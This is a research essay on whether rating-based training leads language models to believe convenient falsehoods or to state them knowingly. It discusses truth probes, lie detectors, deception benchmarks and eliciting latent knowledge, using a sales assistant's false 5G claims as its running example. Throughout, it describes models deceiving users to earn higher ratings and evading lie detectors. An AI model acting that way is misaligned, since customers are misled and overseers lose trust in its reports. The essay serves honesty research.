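# Does training teach AI models to believe convenient falsehoods or to state them knowingly?

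## What it means for a model to believe what it says

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models in stages, and in some stages a model can score better by stating something false. Such training could lead the model to treat the falsehood as true, or to state it while still treating it as false.

Suppose a customer asks an AI shopping assistant whether a certain phone supports 5G. It does not, and the model's training text was clear on this point. But the developers also train the model on customers' ratings of its answers, and customers prefer "yes, it does" to "no". Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Machine Bullshit*, with the product facts supplied in the prompt.

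The assistant's training began long before any customer rated it. In pretraining, a model processes an enormous body of text and at each point assigns probabilities to the possible next words. A training program then adjusts the model so that the word that actually came next becomes more likely. The adjustment is a gradient update. The model consists of billions of numbers, its weights, and for each weight *w* the program works out how a tiny change would affect the score *S*, then nudges the weight in the direction that raises it:

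*w* ← *w* + *η* · ∂*S*/∂*w*

where *η* sets the size of the step. In pretraining, *S* is the (log) probability of text that people wrote, and nobody labels that text true or false. The model picks up that the phone lacks 5G because this helps to predict spec sheets and the complaints of buyers. It also learns to continue text by people who are wrong. As von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, point out, a pretrained model can write as a climate scientist or as a conspiracy theorist who calls climate change a hoax.

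Developers then turn the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they apply the same update to a smaller set of answers they want the model to reproduce. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers. Human raters can score these directly, but usually a second model scores them, having learned to predict the raters' scores. *S* is now the expected score, so the update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

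A model can learn a scorer's mistakes through either fine-tuning or rewards. Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues trained a judge model on flipped truth labels for questions about fruit. They then fine-tuned some models on answers the judge passed as true, and rewarded others according to the probability the judge assigned to an answer being true. The models learned to give false answers about fruit.

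### The possible results

Suppose the training succeeds and the assistant now tells customers that the phone supports 5G. That statement is its report, or assertion. Its belief is the information about the phone that it relies on across tasks, whatever it says when asked directly. This definition leaves open whether the assistant has inner experience. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses "believe" in much the same way, to mean that a model behaves as though a fact were true.

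A sales assistant's false report that a phone supports 5G may express an internalized falsehood, meaning that training has changed the assistant's information about the phone. If a customer whose network is about to switch off everything except 5G asks which phones will work, the assistant includes this one in its list. In a knowing misreport, training has changed only the sales answer, and the assistant still represents the truth. It says "yes" when a customer asks whether the phone supports 5G, but leaves the phone off the list for the customer who needs 5G.

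Indifference to truth shows up over many answers. The assistant has learned to say "yes" to questions about features, and what it represents about a particular phone no longer affects the reply. Liang and colleagues measure this with an index of indifference, 1 − |*r*|. Here *r* is the correlation, across claims, between *p*, the probability that the model places on a claim being true, and *y*, which is 1 if the model asserts the claim and 0 if it denies it. When *r* is near +1, the model's reports follow its beliefs. When *r* is near −1, the model systematically asserts what it represents as false, and when *r* is near zero, its reports have little relation to its beliefs.

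An internalized falsehood looks sincere on this index because a wrong report that follows a wrong belief raises *r*. An assistant that says "yes" about nearly every product will get an *r* close to zero, even if it represents every product correctly. A single answer from that assistant can therefore be a knowing misreport even though its answers as a whole show indifference.

The assistant may also treat the claim as true only within a role. It has learned to play a salesman in whose world the phone has 5G, and while playing him it may even put the phone on the second customer's list. Outside the role, it neither says the phone has 5G nor puts it on the list. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, produced a similar case with historical characters. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character questions and answers per character, using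 low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. The models almost always took on the characters' identities. But when the researchers had a model assert a falsehood from the character's era and then asked whether it was sure, it stood by the claim only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims that were true then and are true now. Often the model dropped the falsehood and went on speaking in character.

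Models can play roles, which makes it harder to say what the model as a whole believes. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently states when it has no incentive to lie. They count any statement that contradicts the default belief as a lie, even if it fits the role, because the user receives the same wrong information either way.

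All of these assistants can give the first customer the same sentence and get the same rating, because the rater scores the answer without access to the computation behind it. Two models that give the same answers with the same probabilities get the same average reward, however they arrive at those answers. The reward on the sales answer therefore cannot by itself determine which assistant the developers end up with. Other factors must also matter, such as what the model represented beforehand, how the update changes the weights, or what other tasks the training includes.

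### Measuring belief

The obvious way to find out what a model believes is to ask it when it has no reason to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this for 30 models in *The MASK Benchmark*. They put each model under pressure to misstate a fact, for instance in a press statement, and separately asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms. When the answer was yes or no, they also asked two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agreed, the researchers treated them as the model's belief, *B*. They counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it differed from *B*, and counted *B* as inaccurate if it differed from the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training, while honesty, if anything, fell.

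This works when the pressure comes from the prompt and the researcher can remove it. When training rewards a falsehood, the pressure is built into the model's weights, and the model may have learned to answer even the neutral question ("does this phone support 5G?") falsely. Researchers therefore use less direct evidence. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest set of such tests in *Believe It or Not*. They planted false facts in models, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F), and checked how far each one behaved like genuine knowledge.

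A truth probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum, that separates true statements from false ones using a model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way from input to output. Researchers fit the probe to activations recorded while the model processes statements known to be true or false, then apply it to the statement in question.

The classifier will pick up anything that separates the true training statements from the false ones. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also what people commonly believe and what an honest assistant would say, so a probe trained on such sentences may detect any of the three. von Klinski and colleagues built tests that separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes they examined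 did worse than chance on this test, tending to rank the wrong answer above the correct one. In another, worked examples in the prompt made the false answer the more likely continuation, which also misled some of the probes. The researchers' own probe, whose training set included questions the model had been instructed to answer wrongly, did far better. The choice of training statements is therefore part of the problem, though the researchers expect that other confusions of this kind remain.

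*Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-7B at the first turn of a conversation, froze it, and found that its readings moved with the answer the model kept after the user spoke again. This could mean that the model's belief changed, or just that the probe was tracking the coming answer. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) offers some evidence that probes capture more than surface features, since probe readings on a model's own answers predicted whether it would retract them.

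A difference in activations also doesn't prove disbelief. Slocum and colleagues trained stricter probes to tell planted falsehoods from true statements, and the probes detected all but the most plausible falsehoods. But the planted documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have relied on that difference.

To measure **multiple-choice probabilities**, a researcher lists possible answers and records the probability that the model gives to each. Liang and colleagues obtained their *p* this way. The method needs no classifier, and it gives a degree of belief where a written answer may give only a yes or a no. However, these probabilities still describe only the model's output. Training that makes the model more likely to say "yes" in conversation can also make it more likely to choose the option marked "yes", without changing the underlying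 information.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which showed in their written reasoning. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. Activations and output probabilities can also disagree. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned a model on wrong answers and found that its multiple-choice probabilities still favored the truth, while a truth probe separated true from false less well.

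**Use in indirect tasks.** A model that believes cakes bake at 450 °F should act on that belief even when nobody has asked about baking temperatures. To test this, Slocum and colleagues had their models write software for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Hofstätter and colleagues tested their models with small choices, such as whether to offer a banana or an apple to a man whose doctor wants him to eat more potassium.

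They also changed the facts given to the model to see whether its answer changed. When they gave one of their fruit-trained models a passage describing apples as low in potassium, it answered that apples are high in it. When the passage described apples as high in potassium, the model answered that they are not a good source. A model that reverses its answer to keep contradicting the passage must be using the passage. These cases are anecdotal, and the method is uninformative when the answer doesn't change.

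Different tasks can also give contradictory evidence about what a model believes. The same kind of model insisted that bananas are green. It picked the apple when choosing a fruit to paint with a child who loved yellow, but the banana when choosing a fruit to add yellow to a still life.

Researchers can also test whether a model maintains a claim when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told their models that someone had just fine-tuned them on a falsehood and that they should answer from first principles. In another test, a second model argued against the falsehood over four turns. When the researchers supplied a falsehood only in the prompt, the model used it in indirect tasks and standard probes classified it as true, but the model often gave it up under challenge.

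However, a model that defends a claim when challenged may only be showing a habit of speech. One of Hofstätter and colleagues' fruit-trained models called apples square and, when asked whether it was sure, said "definitely", though nobody had trained it to reaffirm its answers. Backing down is ambiguous too, since Sturgeon and colleagues' role-playing models abandoned about a third of their true claims when challenged. In the same experiments, models were more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores. The rate rose from about 7% at one standard deviation below the average score to 27% at one above. The connection is real but loose, so a judgment about belief is much safer when several measures agree.

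### Two predictions, and what depends on them

According to the capacity argument, a model trained to state a falsehood will come to believe it. A model that represents the truth but reports something else needs capacity to store both and keep them separate. If the reward depends only on the report, using this extra capacity doesn't increase the reward, so training should free it by replacing the truth with the falsehood.

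According to the capability argument, training should preserve the model's true belief about whether the phone has 5G, even if the model learns to state the falsehood. The model also uses that belief to compare phones, diagnose bad connections and answer technical questions, and it would do worse at all of these if the belief were wrong.

How an investigator can catch a false answer depends on which prediction holds. If the assistant still represents the truth, an investigator can in principle recover it by asking in a setting where the false answer isn't rewarded, or by inspecting the activations. However, Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. If the assistant no longer represents the truth, better tools of this kind will not help, and the investigator has to check the answer against outside evidence. Hofstätter and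 colleagues define deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to believe a falsehood that one does not believe oneself. An assistant that has internalized the falsehood does not meet this definition, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag its answer, although the customer still goes home with the wrong phone.

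## The cost of storing the truth and the assertion separately

The capacity argument is about storage. Written out, it has four premises:

1. A model has a fixed number of parameters (another word for its weights), and some training procedures also penalize large ones.
2. A model whose report differs from its belief needs extra machinery: a place for the false answer, and something that selects it at the right moment.
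3. One record that serves both the report and every other task costs less than two records.
4. When two solutions earn the same reward, training tends to find the cheaper one.

If so, an assistant rewarded for saying "this phone supports 5G" would end up with a single, false record of the phone.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in quite this form, but parts of it appear in work on other problems. The 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* imagines an AI system with a predictor, which predicts what will happen in a room containing a diamond, and a reporter, which answers questions about the room. The reporter could translate what the predictor represents into plain words, or it could work out what a human watching the camera would believe and say that. If the training answers contain no errors, both reporters score equally well, and a penalty on complexity would determine which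 one training produces. Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* applies similar reasoning to goals. It compares models that behave identically in training by how many bits it takes to specify each one in the weights. Writers on human self-deception make a related argument, that believing one's own lie saves the effort of keeping track of both the lie and the truth.

But neither the report nor the talk concludes that the model stops representing the truth. In the diamond example, the predictor represents where the diamond is, whichever reporter training attaches to it. Hubinger assumes the tasks are so demanding that every candidate needs essentially the same world model, a learned representation of how its environment behaves. The capacity argument goes further, because it requires training to save capacity in the world model itself.

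### How much room a falsehood takes

Suppose developers want a model to give false birth dates for 10,000 people, with no pattern to the errors. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, give a formula for the information in a set of facts like this. For a single attribute, and leaving out the cost of listing the possible values, it comes to roughly

*N* · log₂(*N*₀/*N*) + *N* · log₂ *D*

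bits, where the *N* people come from *N*₀ possible names and each date is one of *D* possible dates. Allen-Zhu and Li used 160 million names and 67,200 dates. With *N* = 10,000, picking out a person costs about 14 bits and giving the date costs another 16. Each exception therefore takes 30 bits, and the whole set takes 300,000.

Converting bits into parameters requires knowing how many bits a parameter can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, then calculated the least information a model must contain to recall the facts as accurately as it did. They found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact about 1,000 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that models process). Random sequences have no pattern to learn,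 so a model can predict them only from memory. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, with 3.51 at the usual numerical precision and 3.83 when they doubled the precision.

Less favorable conditions give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only 1 bit per parameter when training presented each fact 100 times. When seven in every eight training tokens were also junk, storage of the useful facts fell to a twentieth of that. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter for random labels. The table applies each figure to the 10,000 false birth dates in a model with 27 billion parameters.

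| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random tokens | 3.6 | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | 2 | 150,000 | 0.0006% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | 1 | 300,000 | 0.001% |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | about 0.8 | 375,000 | 0.001% |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations plus junk | about 0.05 | 6 million | 0.02% |

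These figures give an order of magnitude at best. They come from training new models on artificial data, not from fine-tuning a finished one, and Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models with fewer than 7 million parameters. Still, even if the true capacity were a hundredth of the 2-bit figure, the exceptions would take up less than 0.1% of the model.

A defender of the argument could answer that the model's size is irrelevant because even a large model is already full, so anything new displaces something old. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

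The point about pretraining is fair, but it supports the argument only weakly. At 2 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model holds about 54 billion bits, so the false birth dates would displace about one part in 180,000. If training does sacrifice something, the best thing to sacrifice is whatever helps least with prediction, which is unlikely to be the true answer to a question that customers often ask.

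### Whether training looks for savings

The argument also depends on training favoring the solution that uses less capacity, and the evidence for this is mixed. When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models memorized particular passages until their capacity ran out, and only then shifted toward general patterns. Models with spare capacity did not save it in the same way.

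Hubinger distinguishes two ways that training might work. In the first, the result depends heavily on the route training takes. As evidence, he cites copies of the language model BERT that generalized very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. In the second, nearly every route leads to the simplest solution. For this he cites small networks that answer arithmetic problems poorly for a long time and then converge on the exact method. He leans slightly toward the second view but thinks both are plausible. If the route matters, it matters a good deal that fine-tuning starts from a model that already represents the truth, because erasing the truth earns no extra reward on the sales answer.

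An explicit penalty on the weights does not necessarily remove the true belief. Weight decay, the usual penalty, adds a term to the training loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so it penalizes the size of weights and not the number of facts. A stored truth that no task uses could slowly fade under weight decay. But in low-rank adaptation, weight decay can act only on the small set of added weights. It pulls them toward zero, which moves the model back toward its original state and its true belief.

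### The truth plus a rule

The calculation so far includes a separate entry for every false report. Random birth dates do require this, but the errors that people reward usually have a pattern. An assistant can please customers by leaving its product information unchanged and adding a rule to say yes whenever a customer asks whether a phone has some feature. This rule takes the same amount of storage for ten phones as for ten thousand.

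Pretraining has already taught the model to predict what people say, including what they get wrong, so a rule such as "on this topic, say what the rater thinks" may not require the model to learn a second picture of the world for the rater's beliefs. Paul Christiano argues more generally in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that an AI system that already makes predictions about humans can reuse that machinery to give the answers humans would give, whereas honest answers may require new machinery for translating its internal representations into language.

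*Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests that this imbalance could grow with scale. An honest reporter has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, and this translation may keep getting more complex as the predictor grows. If the predictor works in terms of atoms, for instance, the reporter needs some way to get from atoms to the number of people in a room. Imitating a human means specifying everything the human believes, so a complexity penalty might favor honesty at first. But the complexity of imitation depends only on the human's picture of the world and doesn't increase with the predictor's size. Past a certain size, imitation would be simpler, and the penalty would favor it over honesty. This doesn't support the capacity argument, because the predictor still represents the truth throughout.

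The rule does require extra computation. Hubinger notes that a model can, while answering, work out what its training rewards, so this information is in the activations and takes up no space in the weights. Working it out takes extra steps. A network with few layers may be unable to look up the truth, work out the rater's opinion and choose between them before it has to produce a word. A large network has more steps available, and training doesn't normally penalize it for using them.

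A very short rule of this kind, "say the opposite", would explain why Hofstätter and colleagues' fruit-trained model contradicted both passages about the potassium in apples.

The only part of the second premise that still holds is that separate storage requires an extra condition. A change that affects only what the assistant tells customers has to include a test for whether a customer is asking. A change to the phone's record in every context needs no such test, so it is slightly simpler. But the model needs only one test, however many products it covers, and a sales assistant has other reasons to recognize customers.

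### What rewards can teach

The training method also affects whether a model learns a rule or a list. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model the full false answer to memorize, whereas reinforcement learning gives it only a score. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that each scored answer supplies about one bit. In one experiment, the lab trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. A run of that size could barely convey the 10,000 false birth dates even if every bit were used.

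In practice, reinforcement learning would convey far less, because a model cannot earn reward for an answer it never tries. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, tested this by planting secret codes in the training data of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The questions gave no clue to the codes, so the model could learn them only from training. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of that in eight-digit ones. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question, stored none. The model made 1,536 attempts at each of the two-digit codes that appeared most often, and produced the correct code at most 10 times. It never produced a correct eight-digit code.

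An eight-digit code carries 26.4 bits, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a 30-bit exception. Even supervised fine-tuning needed repetition to store such a code. After three passes over the data, the model retained 4.5 bits of a code that appeared once in the data and 23.8 bits of a code that appeared 16 times.

Reinforcement learning can still strengthen an answer the model already tends to give. On three-digit addition, where the model usually found the right answer on its own, GRPO stored about 57 bits specific to the training examples, compared with about 193 for supervised fine-tuning. Customer ratings are therefore much more likely to teach an assistant to say "yes", or to reinforce a mistake it already makes, than to teach it thousands of unrelated falsehoods. The result covers only one small model and two artificial tasks, so the exact ratio may not hold for others.

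### How tight an adapter has to be

Storage can be scarce when developers train only a small adapter. Low-rank adaptation replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *cBA*, where *c* is a fixed scale, and trains only the thin matrices *B* and *A*. If *W* has *d*_in columns and *d*_out rows, an adapter of rank *r* has *r*(*d*_in + *d*_out) parameters. A rank-1 adapter on one 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has 10,240 parameters. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, it would hold roughly 700 to 1,200 of the false birth dates, far fewer than 10,000.

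The true figure is probably closer to the lower end of that range. Tan and colleagues measured rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models directly and found that they stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. However, the figures were still rising when training stopped, and the larger model had only 1.5 billion parameters. Storage also depended on where the adapter was placed. On the smaller model, an adapter on the layers that process each token separately stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while one of similar size on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stored 0.53. At that lower rate, the 10,240 parameters would hold about 180 exceptions.

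Few developers use an adapter this small. Thinking Machines Lab counts about 3 million parameters in a rank-1 adapter spread across all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B. At 2 bits per parameter, that adapter would have room for 200,000 exceptions. Tan and colleagues count about 40 million parameters in a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model, which would be enough for more than 2 million exceptions at the same rate.

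A model with a full adapter also wouldn't necessarily start to believe its false reports. When Thinking Machines Lab gave adapters more data than they could hold, learning became less efficient, so the first symptom would probably be that the model learns the falsehoods badly. The truth is already stored in the frozen weights, so the adapter needs no room for it and can only interfere with how the model retrieves it. But a full adapter may lack room for the condition that limits a falsehood to conversations with customers. Without that condition, the falsehood would affect other tasks too, and the model would have internalized it in the sense that matters here.

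### The price of a changed belief

The capacity argument accounts for what it takes to keep a true belief, but not for what it takes to replace one. A model that fully believed the false claim that the phone supports 5G would also have to change its beliefs about the phone's modem, frequencies and compatible networks, and conclude that reviewers who complained about the missing 5G were wrong.

Researchers call these further changes ripple effects, a term that *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced. Knowledge editing means changing a particular fact in an existing model without retraining it. The 2023 paper tested prominent editing methods and found that related facts often did not change along with the edited one. Researchers were still working on this problem in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint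 Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

If a model worked out every consequence from one central record, changing that record should change the consequences too. The failures suggest either that models store many of the consequences separately, or that the edits altered the path to one answer and missed the central record. Either way, a consistent false belief takes more work than a false answer. Suppose each of the 10,000 falsehoods has five consequences that the model stores separately, at 30 bits apiece. Replacing everything to keep a single, consistent record would take 1.8 million bits, while a knowing misreport would take the original 300,000 plus the condition.

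The changes that do spread don't have to follow logic, either. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traces ripple effects mainly to correlations in the model's internal representations, which can differ from the connections a person would draw. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) links them to gradient similarity, or how closely the weight changes for learning two facts align in direction. Training on a false claim about one phone could therefore change the model's claims about similar phones without changing its claims about the first phone's modem.

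This evidence doesn't rule out that training changes beliefs, because training need not make a model's beliefs consistent. The assistant could come to believe the claim about 5G without revising its related beliefs, such as the belief that the phone has the old modem. It would then rely on the falsehood in some tasks and on the truth in others, and an investigator could still work out the truth from the beliefs that training left unchanged.

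### Where the argument still has force

In a model with a million parameters, the 10,000 false birth dates would take up 8 to 15% of capacity, depending on which of the two main capacity estimates is used, so storing the true dates as well would use a substantial share. Such a model may also have too few layers to apply a complicated rule. A very small adapter has a similar shortage of room, but mostly for the condition.

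In fine-tuning, the truth has an advantage because the model has already learned it. Training from scratch removes that advantage. A new model has to learn both the true answer and the false one to keep both, and it will learn the true one only if something in its training requires it.

The argument is most plausible for isolated facts. If a model learns a false birth date for an obscure person, almost nothing else it has learned needs to change, and perhaps no other task in its training uses the real date. Keeping the real date then does not improve the model's score, and later updates can overwrite it without lowering that score. This could happen even in a very large model. Whether a phone supports 5G is a less isolated fact, because the assistant needs it whenever a customer compares two phones or asks why a connection is slow.

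## Why broad competence preserves a record of the truth

The capability argument depends on a false belief about 5G making an assistant worse at other tasks, such as comparing phones and diagnosing bad connections. If training scores those tasks against the right answer, each mistake adds to the training loss and pushes the belief back toward the truth.

The strength of this pressure depends on how often training tests the fact. Suppose that tasks of type *i* make up a share *q*ᵢ of training, and that a wrong belief about the phone adds *ℓ*ᵢ to the average loss on them. The capability pressure is

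Σ *q*ᵢ · *ℓ*ᵢ

summed over every task except the sales answer itself. Training would have to save more than this elsewhere before it paid to lose the truth. In a large model there is little to save, since keeping the truth costs roughly one test for whether a customer is asking. So even a fact that training rarely tests could survive, but a fact that training never tests has no protection at all.

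Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for a real assistant. Support for the argument comes from work on related problems, mostly mathematics and small simulations.

### Telling true text from false text

Predicting text already gives a model some reason to separate true statements from false ones. On a web page that calls the moon landing a hoax, the next claim is more likely than usual to be false, so a model that recognizes the first falsehood can better predict what follows. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this incentive is enough to produce a record of what is true.

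They trained small networks on sequences of four items: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability *ρ*, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first pair which kind of sequence it is processing can predict the last item better. When there are very many possible attributes, the average saving is

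*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*)

bits. That is a full bit if half the sequences are true, and about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The researchers' simplest network is a one-layer transformer, a stripped-down version of the design behind most language models. It averages information from the items so far and then rescales the result to a fixed length. Write *S*(*x*) for the direction in the network's activations that stands for subject *x*, *A*(*y*) for the direction that stands for attribute *y*, and *g*(*x*) for the correct attribute of *x*. After training, the two items of the first pair contribute roughly

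subject *x*: −*a*₁ *S*(*x*) + *b*₁ *A*(*g*(*x*))

attribute *y*: *a*₂ *S*(*g*⁻¹(*y*)) − *b*₂ *A*(*y*)

with all four coefficients positive. For "France, Paris", the France terms have opposite signs and so do the Paris terms, so they largely cancel. For "France, Rome", the four terms point in four different directions (France, Paris, Italy and Rome) and nothing cancels. The squared length of the sum is therefore smaller for a true pair, by 2*a*₁*a*₂ + 2*b*₁*b*₂. Rescaling magnifies a short vector more than a long one, including the part that predicts the next attribute. The network ends up confident after a true pair and hesitant after a false one.

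This comparison works only if the network has already memorized the right attribute, and training does proceed in that order. In a version where every parameter could change, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true sequences, the network memorized the correct attributes within 1,000 batches and then predicted them with near certainty even in false sequences. A linear classifier could separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network began to lower the probability of the correct attribute in false sequences. The separation came later when 99.9% of the sequences were true, and it never came when all of them were true. Small transformers trained on ordinary factual sentences also went through both phases, although the researchers trained them on a single kind of fact at a time.

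The researchers also tested whether a large pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, behaves as the theory predicts. When asked what language someone speaks, the model gave the correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. They then took the difference between the model's average activations on true and false statements, and added three times that difference to one layer. This tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. The direction of that difference therefore affects what the model says, which a probe alone can't establish.

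This supports the capability argument because the small network needs the correct attributes to recognize text that departs from them. In a false sequence, it still stores the correct attribute and gives it a lower probability, which is close to a knowing misreport. But "true" in this experiment means only "most often paired with the subject in training". If training text repeated the claim that the phone supports 5G and rarely contradicted it, the same mechanism would class the falsehood as true.

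The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is also weaker than the theory requires. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had labeled events as certainly true or certainly false, and found that two events from the same article were both "false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels describe whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate sentence such as "the bridge did not collapse" could count as false. The clustering may therefore partly reflect articles about things that did not happen. The researchers describe their mechanism as one of several possibilities and do not expect large models to use exactly the same one.

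### How wrong a model can be without paying for it

Reinforcement learning offers a more exact account of which errors cost something. An agent in state *s* takes an action *a*, receives a reward and moves to a new state *s*′. Its model of the environment consists of the expected rewards *r*(*s*, *a*) and the probabilities of each next state. A policy *π* is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function *v* gives each state a number for how good it is to be there. The Bellman update revises these numbers by looking one step ahead:

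*T*_π *v*(*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* · *v*(*s*′)]

Here E is the average over the actions that *π* would choose and the next states that the model predicts. The number *γ*, which is below 1, discounts future rewards. Repeating the update gives the long-run value of following the policy.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent if they produce the same updates for every policy in one chosen set and every value function in another. An agent that plans with only those policies and value functions does equally well with either model, even if one of them is badly wrong.

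Suppose a customer who buys a certain phone ends up with 5G, 4G only, or no service. There is one action, no immediate reward, and *γ* is 0.9. One task assigns a value of 1 to any service, while another assigns 1 to 5G and 0 to the other outcomes.

| | 5G | 4G only | No service | Update, any service | Update, 5G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Wrong model | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

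An agent judged only on whether customers get service can use the wrong model forever. It could also use any other model that puts the chance of no service at 0.2, however that model divides the remaining 0.8. The 5G task rules out all of these models except the true one.

Grimm and colleagues prove the general pattern. Adding policies or value functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models, and if the true model is among the candidates, it always stays in the set. They also bound how fast the set shrinks. With |*S*| states, |*A*| actions, *m* independent policies and *k* independent value functions, the acceptable models differ in at most

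|*S*| · (|*S*||*A*| − *mk*)

dimensions. For 10 states and 4 actions, a model has 360 free probabilities. Four independent policies and five independent value functions leave at most 200 dimensions, and ten value functions leave none, so only the truth remains.

A new task constrains a model's beliefs further only if it is independent of the earlier tasks. In the phone example, a third task that values 5G at 2 and 4G at 1 would add no constraint, because its values are the sum of the other two tasks' values, and any model that passes those two also passes the third. Training an assistant on thousands of similar questions may therefore constrain its beliefs less than training it on a few very different tasks.

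The same paper gives the capacity argument some support. Grimm and colleagues compared task-fitted models with models trained to predict every transition as well as possible, and limited the capacity of both. In a navigation task and a game of catching a falling object, agents planning with the task-fitted models did better at every capacity tested, especially when capacity was tight. A model trained to predict everything uses part of its limited capacity on details that never affect a decision. Such training can even fail to find a model that would have handled the required tasks perfectly. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes from this line of work that a globally accurate model is enough for planning but unnecessary, and unattainable with finite capacity.

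This gives an agent a reason to neglect facts that no task uses, but much less reason to get a useful fact wrong. It also allows an agent to state falsehoods it doesn't believe. A perfectly accurate model of the assistant's environment would include both the phone's lack of 5G and the fact that customers reward "yes". An assistant using that model to plan for good ratings would still say "yes".

In the strict sense, however, value equivalence applies only to agents that plan with explicit rewards and values. A language model that predicts text usually has no specified rewards or values, and Yu and colleagues treat value equivalence as only an informal analogy in such cases.

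### Recovering a model of the world from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to pursue enough different goals must have learned how its environment works, whatever its design or training. Its behavior contains a model of the environment even if the agent was not built with a separate one.

The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its transition probabilities stay fixed over time. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a room and then performing an action there, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the highest achievable chance. This is called a regret bound because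 it limits the agent's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best possible agent.

The proof extracts the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door opens with an unknown probability each time the agent pushes it. An investigator sets the goal "either the door opens at most *k* times in 20 pushes, or it opens more than *k* times", and requires the agent to commit to one side by its first move. An optimal agent picks the more likely side. If it picks "more than 5" when *k* is 5 and "at most 6" when *k* is 6, the probability must be near 6/20, or 0.3. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment without access to the agent's activations.

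If the true probability of a transition is *P*, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, this comes to 0.37 at depth 5, 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. Agents that can carry out longer plans must have more accurate models.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified form of the procedure on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed some goals completely. The average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at the rate the theorem would suggest. This makes the result more relevant to real systems, which also fail some tasks completely.

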